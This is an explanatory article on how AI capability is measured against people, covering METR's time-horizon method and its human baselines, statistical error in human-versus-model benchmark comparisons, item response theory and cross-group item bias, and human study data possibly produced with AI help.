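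Suppose a model has a horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 0.6 per doubling, roughly the average slope according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). An 8-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the model's chance of success is 1 ÷ (1 + *e*<sup>1.2</sup>), or 23%. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, and 1.39 ÷ 0.6 is 2.3, so the 80% horizon is 2.3 doublings shorter than 120 minutes, or about 24 minutes.

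| Task length | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |
| 16 hours | 14% |
| 32 hours | 8% |

Similar tasks tend to produce similar results, so METR gives less weight to tasks from large families. Each task's weight is one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 crossword tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

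A model with a two-hour horizon is expected to solve about half of the tasks that take people two hours. The model's own running time plays no part in the calculation. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that a model's repeated runs on a task all ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. At its horizon, a model is therefore closer to reliably solving half of the tasks and reliably failing the other half than to having an even chance on each one.

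The 80% horizon is calculated from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon, not measured separately, as METR (2026) explained in a January note on the measure's limitations. Two numbers, *h* and *β*, determine the entire curve. The 80% horizon seems more practical, since few employers want work that fails half the time, and in the original study it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. However, if a new model improves only on very long tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the model got no worse at anything.

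### What the clock recorded

Kwa and colleagues combined three sets of tasks, and measured length differently in each.

| Task set | Tasks | Length | Who supplied the human data | Human data used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | METR staff | 236 successes in 249 attempts |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Outside contractors | 286 successes, from about 460 attempts |
| RE-Bench | 7 | Fixed at 8 hours | Outside contractors | Average score after 7 to 9 hours |

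HCAST supplies most of the tasks that matter for recent models. They range from looking up a fact on Wikipedia to speeding up a financial program by writing code for a graphics chip, which takes people about 8 hours. Contractors worked in the same software environment as the models while METR recorded their screens. They earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other contractors. METR excluded failed attempts and those with problems, such as the use of forbidden AI tools.

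The RE-Bench tasks are machine-learning research problems with no natural finishing point. METR gave people 8 hours and asked for the best result they could get. METR therefore chose the task length rather than measuring it, and used the human data to set the pass mark, which is the average score of people who worked for 7 to 9 hours. Many participants must have scored below that mark.

SWAA tasks are single steps, such as picking which of four files probably contains a password. METR's usual setup adds seconds or tens of seconds to each recorded time, which is too much for tasks this short, so staff answered in a web app built for the purpose. The team also dropped tasks that more than one person failed, which helps explain why nearly all the attempts succeeded.

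Even a precisely measured completion time can include a lot besides work on the task. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer, so a 10-minute task might contain under 3 minutes of actual work. People also spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things they had once known, such as how to set up a particular network connection.

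The choice of people matters more than either of these. On METR's own code, maintainers were 5 to 18 times as fast as contractors. If that ratio held for all tasks, a model with a horizon of 120 minutes in contractors' time would, with the same successes, have a horizon of 7 to 24 minutes in maintainers' time. Kwa and colleagues suggest interpreting the horizon as the time a skilled person who is new to the project would need. A company that wants to compare a model with its longest-serving engineer needs a much smaller number.

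### People have a horizon too

The formula can also be applied to people. Kwa and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to the baseliners' successes and failures and found a horizon of about 1.5 hours. By January 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 5 hours and 20 minutes, more than three times as long.

METR considers the human horizon of 1.5 hours artificially low. It paid people for up to 8 hours per task, so it expected their horizon to be around 8 hours. Some contractors lacked the expertise for a particular task, and the pay scheme encouraged others to give up early. Kwa and colleagues therefore warn against comparing the human horizon directly with a model's, and METR doesn't conclude that models overtook professionals at this work in 2025.

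This is a good reason to distrust the 1.5-hour figure, but it doesn't show that the 8-hour figure is correct. Some people surely worked hard and failed. Finding the right figure would require separating them from those who left early, or paying a new group in a way that gives them no reason to leave early.

The same failures affect the models' horizons, because METR leaves them out when it calculates task length. Suppose six people try a task. Three finish, in 2, 3 and 4 hours, and three stop after 5 hours without finishing. The geometric mean of the successful times is 2.9 hours. Counting the other three at 5 hours raises it to 3.8 hours, which is still too low, because they would have needed more than 5 hours each, if they could have finished at all. Leaving out failures therefore makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, which understates the horizon of a model that solves them.

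Kwa and colleagues acknowledged this bias in 2025 and expected it to be worst for the longest tasks, where often fewer than half of the human attempts succeeded. ErnestScribbler (2026) has since estimated its size in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong on November 29. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. For Claude Opus 4.5, that would mean a horizon of about 7 to 8 hours instead of 5 hours and 20 minutes.

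How much of this correction to accept depends on why people failed. If the three people in the example were stuck, their 5 hours are evidence that the task is long, but if they were bored, their attempts are only weak evidence of its length. METR's account of its pay scheme suggests a mixture of the two, so the true correction could well be smaller.

Another known error has the opposite effect and makes models' horizons look too long. A task's length may be based on only two or three successful human attempts, so the recorded times are noisy. The tasks with the longest recorded times will include a disproportionate number whose baseliners happened to be slow. On average, the true lengths of these tasks are shorter than recorded, and so is the horizon of a model that solves half of them. In a March note on its modeling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for this noise might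 lower the horizons of leading models by about 30%, with a plausible range of zero to 60%.

The two corrections are about the same size and would partly cancel, so applying both would change the published figures less than applying only one. Any single horizon is still approximate.

### Should models only have to be as reliable as people?

METR's 50% standard is arbitrary, and people don't always meet it. If professionals complete only 30% of the 16-hour tasks they attempt, a model that completes 35% outperforms them, even though its 50% horizon is well below 16 hours. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore proposes measuring the task length up to which a model is at least as reliable as people. Measured this way against METR's baseliners, the horizon of the best models had been doubling every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for the 50% horizon.

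The idea is reasonable, but it can produce absurd numbers. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* takes its title from the result for Claude Opus 4.5, a horizon of about 844,000 years.

The cause is mostly geometry. The measure looks for the point where the model's curve crosses the human curve. If both curves are logistic, with horizons *h*<sub>m</sub> for the model and *h*<sub>p</sub> for people, and slopes *β*<sub>m</sub> and *β*<sub>p</sub>, they cross at the length *t* given by:

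log₂ *t* = log₂ *h*<sub>m</sub> + *β*<sub>p</sub>(log₂ *h*<sub>m</sub> − log₂ *h*<sub>p</sub>) ÷ (*β*<sub>m</sub> − *β*<sub>p</sub>)

The last term divides by the difference between the slopes. When the two curves fall at nearly the same rate, that difference is close to zero, so the crossing point moves far beyond any task anyone has attempted.

The point where a model's curve crosses the human curve can change greatly with the assumptions about people, even if the model's curve stays the same. If a model has a horizon of 320 minutes and a slope of 0.6, and people have a horizon of 90 minutes and a slope of 0.4, the curves cross at about 67 hours. Raising the human slope to 0.55 moves the crossing point to about 370 million minutes, or 700 years. If the human slope is still 0.4 but METR is right that a fair human horizon would be 8 hours, the curves cross at 2.4 hours.

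So this measure depends most on the part of its data that METR trusts least. It could be useful with better human data, especially if evaluators reported how often people and models succeed at tasks of each length instead of the crossing point. Readers could then see, for example, that a model was ahead on 4-hour tasks, without anyone extrapolating to 700 years.

### Longer tasks, fewer timed people

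To measure a model, METR needs some tasks that the model usually fails. As models improve, these tasks have to be longer, which makes it harder to time people on them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took contractors 8 hours or less, and that much longer ones are now needed.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228. The number of tasks of 8 hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but the number of those with a measured human time fell from six to five. The other 26 have estimated times.

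Estimated completion times have also become more common across the whole set. In the original study, researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks, or about 12%, using similar tasks and informal trial runs. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the tasks in the larger set have an expert's estimate because METR had no usable human time, for example when too few people succeeded.

Timing people on long tasks is expensive. METR typically has about four people attempt each task, so a 32-hour task would take 128 hours of work if everyone finished. At $90 an hour, the rate in the login example, that task would cost $11,520 before bonuses, recruitment and the review of recordings. Fifty such tasks would cost $576,000 and take 6,400 hours, about two and a half times all the human work in the original study. If half the attempts failed, each task's length would be based on only two people's times.

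Timing people on long tasks is difficult for reasons besides money. A 32-hour task takes four full working days, and the people most able to do it usually have jobs. They would have to stay motivated throughout and avoid AI tools that they may use every day. Longer tasks also allow more interruptions unrelated to the task's difficulty.

Estimates for the best models become very imprecise when there are few long tasks. Cotra (2026), a METR researcher, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because the set has few very long tasks, their human times are often guesses, and the model could already do nearly all of the tasks. When a model passes almost every task, there are few failures from which to estimate its limit.

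METR had few tasks even in the middle of the range. *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025 the best models had horizons of 1 to 4 hours, and METR had only 14 tasks of that length. The topics of those tasks were public, so an AI developer could raise its model's horizon by training on similar work, perhaps without intending to. With so few tasks, an error in one human completion time also has a larger effect on the result.

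METR's intervals don't fully reflect these problems. To calculate them, METR repeatedly resamples the task families, tasks and runs and measures how much the horizon varies, but it treats the human times as exact. When ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in the human times, the intervals widened by 14%. That modest increase accounts only for random error. If the human times were all too high or all too low by as much as people typically differ from each other, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon could then be anywhere from 2.3 to 12.3 hours.

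METR published a larger revision on November 20, 2026, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The paper's full title includes the claim that measuring those capabilities is becoming more difficult. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that should take people far longer than the earlier ones, along with more open-ended tasks that require judgment.

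On some of the new tasks, completion times are no longer the most useful data to collect from people. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The time someone takes to design an evaluation means little unless somebody else can tell whether the design works, so on tasks like this METR needs people to grade the work at least as much as it needs people to complete the tasks for timing.

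### Do longer tasks get harder at a steady rate?

METR fits its curve on the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a curve that could bend but never go down, and they used the same curve for all the systems.

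The relationship was close to a straight line over most of the range, but the curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A 25-minute task was hardly more difficult for the AI systems than a 3-minute one. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look equally large on METR's plot.

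To check that the flexible curve wasn't just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results on each group using a curve fitted to the other four. Their method beat a version of METR's logistic curve on all 12 measures of accuracy, mainly because it predicted results better for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

Reading time may explain part of the flat stretch. Longer instructions increase the time people need for a short task without making the task harder for a model, which reads almost instantly. In the 50 recordings that Kwa and colleagues watched, reading took up a large part of the time on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes. Researchers could test this explanation by starting the clock only after people finish reading, as METR already did with the general instructions for its shortest tasks.

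METR had already considered much of this. In a January note, it wrote that a flexible curve would be better, but that it kept the simpler one partly because it was easier to understand. Its staff had also tried flexible curves, but they fitted a separate one for each model, and these predicted no better than the logistic curve. Fitting one shared curve uses the data from all the models to estimate where it bends. In March, METR thought that letting a task's difficulty for models differ from its human time was relatively unlikely to move results outside the published intervals. Nguyen and Fithian found that this change did move results outside the intervals for some of the systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

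Today's models passed the flat stretch long ago, so the finding now matters mainly as a warning that there may be another flat or steep stretch for tasks longer than 30 hours. Finding one would require reliable human times for very long tasks, which METR mostly lacks.

Nguyen and Fithian's analysis also gives some support to METR's plot. It estimates each system's general ability without converting it into minutes, and these estimates, once rescaled, almost exactly match METR's published horizons. The plot may therefore rank and space the models well even where its labels in minutes are wrong.

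In some fields, human time hardly predicts whether a model succeeds. METR found a weak relationship for questions about videos, where a person may need an hour to watch the footage for an easy question. METR leaves a benchmark out of its main comparison across fields if more than half of the models have a slope below 0.25. A slope below 0.25 means that doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28, compared with 1.82 at a slope of 0.6.

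A critic quoted in Transformer, an AI publication, objected that many of the human times in METR's comparison across fields were annotators' guesses. Agreement between benchmarks is weaker evidence if their times share the same kind of error.

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. It also tried a different formula, in which success decays exponentially with human time. The two formulas ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave similar horizons. The choice of human baseline seems to matter more than the choice of formula, because the horizons depended on which baseline the researchers used. The paper treats the horizons as summaries of one benchmark, not as fixed properties of the models.

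Horizons from benchmarks can also be far longer than those from everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared figures from inside OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons at 80% success, which were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The METR-style horizons were extrapolated from another index of AI ability rather than measured by METR, which may account for some of the gap. METR's own work would also lead us to expect some of it. Kwa and colleagues found that models do worse on "messier" tasks of the same length, such as those with changing conditions or limited resources, and employees who know their company's systems work much faster than contractors.

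### The trend is firmer than any single horizon

METR's best-known claim is that models' time horizons grow exponentially. In the original study, horizons doubled every 207 days between 2019 and 2025 (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240 days). Kwa and colleagues trust this trend more than any single model's horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all the models' horizons in the same direction.

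Errors in human times often cancel out of the doubling time. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would also be twice as long, but the doubling time would be unchanged. Consistent with this, ErnestScribbler found that changing the treatment of human times moved the horizons a good deal but never moved the doubling time by more than 10%. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth either.

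An error of this kind shifts the forecast date but not the doubling rate. An error by a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at 207 days per doubling, a forecast of when models will reach a given horizon would be off by about eight months.

The error doesn't cancel if it is larger for long tasks than for short ones, or the reverse. Kwa and colleagues found this with SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Annotators estimated how long each problem would take an engineer who already knew something about the code, and their estimates for the easiest problems were much shorter than the contractors' actual times. These low estimates make the horizons of older, weaker models too short, so growth since then looks too fast. On this benchmark, horizons appeared to double about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for 2024 models.

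The January revision also changed the trend, though by less.

| | Original task set | January 2026 task set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |

The older model's horizon fell and the newer models' rose, so the line became steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It had also revised the human time estimates for 26 tasks. The two doubling times are compatible given their margins of error. They aren't independent, though, because the two sets share 155 tasks, as *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) notes in its own reanalysis.

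Analysis choices matter more as models approach the top of the range of task lengths. In March, METR reported that correcting a mistake in its curve fitting lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones.

Errors in the completion times assigned to the longest tasks could make recent progress look faster or slower than it is. If experts overestimate how long a 20-hour task takes, the newest models' horizons are too long and recent progress looks too fast. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may instead have given its hardest tasks to its strongest baseliners. Their quick times would make those tasks look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and recent progress would look too slow. Testing this requires data on which person did which task, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for it.

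More human data would help most here. If METR timed people on even ten of the 26 long tasks whose completion times it had only estimated in January, it could see whether its estimates tend to be too high or too low and correct the rest. Four attempts at each of ten 16-hour tasks would cost about $58,000 at $90 an hour.

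## How can one tell whether a difference between human and model scores is real?

Suppose 12 people take a 100-question benchmark and average 60%, with a standard deviation of 25 points, while a model scores 70%. Dividing 25 by √12 gives a standard error of 7.2 points, which is how far the average of 12 people typically falls from the average of the reference population. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval extends 2.2 standard errors in each direction, from about 44% to 76%. The model's score lies inside this interval, so the result doesn't show that the model beats the average person.

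The result doesn't show that people and the model are equal either. The gap could be anything from a 6-point lead for people to a 26-point lead for the model. If the average and spread stayed the same, the study would need 27 people for the interval to exclude the model's 70%. An 80% chance of detecting a true 10-point gap would require about 50.

The interval describes the average score, and individual scores vary much more. If the population averages 60% with a standard deviation of 25 points, and scores follow a bell curve, a model at 70% outscores about two-thirds of people.

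### Why 100 runs of a model don't replace more people

The calculation so far accounts for chance only in who took the test. The gap also depends on which questions are in the benchmark and how the model happened to answer them in that run.

To extend the example, suppose that across questions, the share of people who can answer has a standard deviation of 30 points, the model's chance of success has a standard deviation of 35 points, and the two have a correlation of 0.4. The table shows how many points each source adds to the standard error of the gap. The combined standard error is the square root of the sum of their squares.

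| Source of variation | 12 people, 1 model run | 12 people, 100 model runs | 48 people, 1 model run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which people took the test | 7.2 | 7.2 | 3.6 |
| Which questions it contains | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| How the model answers in a given run | 3.0 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| Combined | 8.6 | 8.1 | 5.9 |

The extra 99 runs produce 9,900 more answers but reduce the standard error by only half a point, while testing 36 more people produces 3,600 more answers and reduces it by 2.7 points.

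Repetition has limits even when no people are involved. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of a model's average score into two parts:

(variance between questions + average variance between repeated answers to a question) ÷ number of questions

Asking a model each question *K* times reduces only the variance due to randomness in its answers, which is divided by *K*. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Two answers per question then reduce the total variance by a third, four reduce it by half, and more repeats can never reduce it by more than two-thirds. In this example, 100 runs on 100 questions are about as precise as one run on 294 questions.

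Lowering the temperature to zero makes the model answer less randomly, but it isn't a solution because it can increase the variance between questions. A question that the model gets right 60% of the time may become one it always gets right, and a question it gets right 40% of the time may become one it always gets wrong. In one of Miller's examples, the variance between questions triples.

Whether to count the variation between questions depends on the claim being made. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance on all questions like them. Someone who cares only about these 100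 questions can ignore the second row of the table. Similarly, ignoring the first row limits the claim to these 12 people, who are rarely the only people of interest.

Two tasks with the same average score can need different kinds of extra data. In an example from NIST's *New Report*, the tested models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. The models answered each table question more consistently across repeated runs than each logic question, but the table questions differed more from each other. Adding questions would therefore help most on the table task, while repeating the same questions more times would help most on the logic task.

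Questions that come in groups provide less information than the same number of independent questions. Miller looked at DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Treating the questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.44 points, and allowing for the shared passages gave 1.34. The same problem affects *Humanity's First Exam*, whose 544 questions are variations on 136. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's (2026) finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

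None of these calculations can correct for poor test conditions. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, viewing conditions changed human accuracy by 14 points. Testing more people under the wrong conditions would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

### Estimating the gap question by question

When people and a model answer the same questions, researchers can take each question and subtract the share of people who got it right from the share of model runs that did, then average the differences. The standard error of this average is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of questions.

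In the example, the differences have a standard deviation of √(30² + 35² − 2 × 0.4 × 30 × 35), or about 36 points, if the model has been run enough times to make its noise negligible. Over 100 questions, the standard error is 3.6 points. It would have been 4.6 points if people and the model had answered separate random sets of 100 questions. Pairing the scores by question helps because a hard question tends to lower both, and subtracting removes that shared effect. Pairing helps less when the correlation between the two scores is weaker.

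This calculation treats the 12 people as if they were the whole population, and puts the model's lead at between 3 and 17 points. Once we allow for variation in who took the test, the range widens to about −7 to 27 points, so the model is not clearly ahead.

A mixed-effects model handles people and questions together. A simple version is:

log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *β*<sub>0</sub> + *β*<sub>1</sub>*M* + *u* + *v* + *wM*

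Here *p* is the chance that a test-taker answers a question correctly, and *M* is 1 for a model and 0 for a person. The main result is *β*<sub>1</sub>, the model's advantage in log-odds. If *β*<sub>1</sub> is 0.5, a model has about a 71% chance of getting a question right when a typical person has a 60% chance.

The terms *u* and *v* are random effects for the test-taker and the question. The software treats both as samples from larger populations and estimates how much they vary. The last term, *w*, lets the model's advantage differ from question to question. Leaving it out assumes the advantage is the same on every question and usually makes the interval too narrow. Not everyone has to answer every question, which is useful when people can finish only part of a long benchmark.

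If only one AI model takes the test, the analysis can't separate that model's ability from a general advantage of AI models over people, so the result applies only to that model. Entering 100 runs of the model as 100 participants would only hide this problem.

Testing many models can support broader conclusions than testing one. In *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) tested 313 people and 25 models in four languages, counting each model as one participant. In one question, Mary said that Paul would get €50 if he mowed the lawn, and the lawn has not been mowed. People usually conclude that Paul did not get the money, although strict logic leaves this open. Some models followed the strict logic and missed the everyday meaning.

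People may also vary more or less than models do. Bao and Srikumar (2026), in *The Machine's Internal Clock*, estimated the variation in each group separately. Their 60 participants and 14 models read pairs of short stories and chose which event felt longer, such as an evening of chores or one spent staring at a ceiling fan. On average, the models gave the answer predicted by psychology 17 percentage points more often than people did. Every effect that people showed went in the same direction in the models, so a test of direction alone would have missed the difference.

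In both studies, the models are a weaker sample than the people. Researchers choose models by hand, and several often come from the same developer, so 25 models provide less independent evidence than 25 unrelated people do.

### One try, a vote or the best of five?

The choice of summary can create an apparent gap between people and models that perform equally well. Suppose every person and every model run has an 80% chance of answering any question correctly, and all mistakes are independent.

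| What the score should show | Human figure | Model figure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well a single attempt goes | Average individual score | Average score of single runs | 80% |
| How well a group decides | Majority vote of five people | Majority vote of five runs | 94% |
| Whether anyone or any run can succeed | At least one of five people is right | At least one of five runs is right | 99.97% |
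| Whether success is dependable | All five people are right | All five runs are right | 33% |

A fair comparison uses two figures from the same row. A vote among people would score 14 points above a single model run, while a model's best of five would score 20 points above the average person. GLUE's human score was a majority vote of five, so comparing it with a single model run could favor people in the same way. Even within a row, runs of one model tend to repeat the same mistakes, so a vote among five different models is a closer match for a vote among people.

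The best-of-five figure is useful only if something can identify the correct attempt. Automated tests can do that on a coding task, but a user with five different answers to a medical exam question still has to guess which one is right.

Real mistakes are far from independent. García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues (2026), in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, compared models with candidates on Spain's January 2026 exams for specialty training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. On average across 828 four-option questions, 62.5% of the candidates who answered a question got it right. The most popular answer was right on 681 of the questions, or 82%. If thousands of candidates had each leaned toward the right answer and made mistakes independently, the most popular answer would have been right more often. Instead, on each of the other 147 questions,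 more candidates chose a particular wrong option than the right one.

Models also shared mistakes. Six configurations (GPT-5.2 at three effort settings and three Claude 4.5 models) each scored between 85% and 91% on the nursing exam. If their mistakes had been independent, they would almost never have all missed the same question, but they all missed 17 of the 220. Some of those 17 may be among the 20 questions that the researchers sent without the accompanying image. The majority vote scored 91.4%, barely above the best single configuration's 90.9%.

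The models averaged 93% across all four exams, which was 31 points above the average candidate and 11 points above the score for the candidates' most popular answers. The second comparison pools the candidates' answers but not the models'.

### Placing people and models on one scale

Average accuracy gives every question equal weight. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human tests, instead estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates stronger from weaker test-takers. In the common two-parameter version, the chance of a correct answer is:

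*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*<sup>−*a*(*θ* − *b*)</sup>)

Here *θ* is the test-taker's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination, or how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, that chance is 50%. For a test-taker one unit above the difficulty, it is 73% if *a* is 1, 95% if *a* is 3 and 57% if *a* is 0.3. METR's time-horizon curve has the same shape, with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans in place of difficulty.

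Software finds the test-takers' abilities and the questions' difficulties and discriminations that best fit everyone's answers. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) points out that two test-takers with the same accuracy can get different ability estimates if they miss questions with different discriminations. Test-takers who answered different questions can also be compared, as long as enough questions link them.

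The scale has no natural zero, since adding the same number to every ability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, so researchers have to choose one. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) first fitted a simpler version of the formula to people's answers, setting the human average to 0 and the standard deviation to 1, and then used the resulting difficulties to score the models. On this scale, a model at 1.5 should be 1.5 standard deviations above the average person.

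That interpretation assumes, among other things, that a single ability explains the answers. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) notes that tests of people usually reveal several abilities, but suggests that one may be enough for language models because they all learn mainly by predicting internet text.

Results from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 57 subjects, support this only in part. In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, Takayama and Shimizu (2026) found that one dimension accounted for 64% of the variation between models' answers in high school psychology, but only 21% in high school mathematics. They also estimated a discrimination of zero for 3,697 of the 14,042 questions, which means stronger models were no more likely than weaker ones to get them right. Those questions might still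 separate strong students from weak ones.

Another assumption is that the test-takers are independent, so repeated runs of one model don't count as extra test-takers. The test conditions must also be comparable. For 22 models on two leaderboards, ability estimates shifted systematically between the two, partly because one leaderboard scored models on the probability they gave the correct answer and the other checked the answer they produced.

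The strongest assumption is that each question has the same difficulty and discrimination for people and models.

### When a question is hard for people and easy for models

Measurement invariance, discussed earlier, requires people and models with the same level of a trait to have the same chance of giving each answer. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) distinguish strong invariance from a weaker form, in which scores rise with the trait at the same rate in both groups but may start from different points. Degrees Celsius and kelvins are related in this way, since a rise of 10 means the same on both scales but a reading of 300 doesn't. According to Lin, researchers need strong invariance to compare the groups' scores directly.

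Psychologists call it differential item functioning when people and models with the same ability have different chances of answering a particular question correctly. For example, a question about the exact wording of a regulation might have a difficulty of 0 for people and −2 for models. If its discrimination is 1, a person with an ability of 0 has a 50% chance of getting it right, while a model with the same ability has an 88% chance.

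The Mantel–Haenszel test, which *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) uses to compare groups of models, sorts test-takers into ability bands and compares the groups' odds of answering a question correctly within each band. Suppose that in one band, 30 of 50 people and 45 of 50 models answer correctly. The odds are 1.5 for people and 9 for models, so the odds ratio is 6. If the combined ratio across the bands is far from 1, the question is easier for one group than for equally able members of the other.

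This test is harder to use with people and models than with two groups of students. If the best models outscore nearly everyone, the top band has few or no people to compare them with. And if every question were two units easier for models, the data would look the same as if the models had two more units of ability. So the test can only show that some questions favor models more than other questions do.

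García-Hidalgo and colleagues couldn't run a formal test of this kind because they had no individual candidates' answers. Instead, they compared the share of candidates who got each question right with the share of 12 model configurations that did. The correlation was 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.45). They then simulated the correlation they would expect if people and models shared a single scale of difficulty and the models simply had more ability. The simulated correlation was 0.63, well above 0.40, even though it was limited by all 12 configurations getting the same 81% of the questions right.

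In the real results, more than half of the candidates got each of 147 questions wrong that every configuration got right. The simulation predicted about 51 such questions. There were no questions that at least 80% of candidates got right and most configurations got wrong, but the simulation predicted that too, so it isn't evidence of a difference.

This is good evidence against a simple shared scale, though it has weaknesses. The 12 configurations came from only four models, and each ran once. Missing images made some questions artificially hard for models, but they can't fully explain the low correlations, because the psychology exam had no image questions and its correlation was still only 0.49. García-Hidalgo and colleagues also caution that other kinds of single scale might fit.

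The wrong answers looked more like human mistakes. When a configuration made a mistake, it chose the candidates' most common wrong answer 64% of the time, about what we would expect if it chose among the wrong options the way candidates did.

Other studies have found weaker or less consistent agreement about difficulty:

- *Assessing the Efficacy of Ortho GPT* found no significant correlation between models' correct answers and how hard orthopedic exam questions were for medical students. That doesn't prove there is none.
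- For 22 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, NIST reports only a weak relationship between difficulty for the models and the difficulty labels that the question writers had assigned. The labels may not be accurate for people either.

A good result on a standard check of internal consistency doesn't establish invariance. In *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026), a scale of mobile-device skills got almost the same result on that check for people (0.938) and for models playing human characters (0.937). But *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* describes earlier work in which models' answers to a personality questionnaire could look consistent on the same check, even though the questions didn't group into traits as they do for people.

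Even scores from two models, or from one test in two languages, are not always on the same scale. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) had models answer a 44-item personality questionnaire in place of real people. In five comparisons between pairs of models, 17 to 22 of the items differed in how strongly they were related to the underlying trait. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) tested models on translated benchmarks and found that, after allowing for ability, an average of 32% of MMLU questions and 48% of grade-school math questions differed significantly in difficulty from the English versions.

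Romero and colleagues want to put AI systems on scales based on the world's population. They anticipate the objection that difficulty works differently for people and AI, and reply that human and AI mistakes are correlated as long as researchers measure difficulty well. The Spanish exams partly support them, since the correlation of 0.40 is clearly above zero. But a correlation that low is enough only for a rough scale, and small gaps on it could easily reflect the choice of questions.

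The models' higher scores on the Spanish exams are still real, but they don't show that a model scoring 93% has the same medical competence as a candidate scoring 93%. A formal test of this would need individual answers from candidates, of whom Spain admitted 34,553 to the 2026 exams. It would also need many distinct models, including some weak enough to score in the same range as the candidates.

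## What if the people tested used AI, or were not people?

Some of the human scores in an online study may have come from AI, and confidence intervals don't account for this. Nobody can see whether a participant has pasted the question into a chatbot. About half a year after ChatGPT came out, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, reran a summarizing task on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They recorded workers' keystrokes and used a program to classify the finished text as human or synthetic. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model, but didn't know whether the rate would be as high on tasks that suit language models less well.

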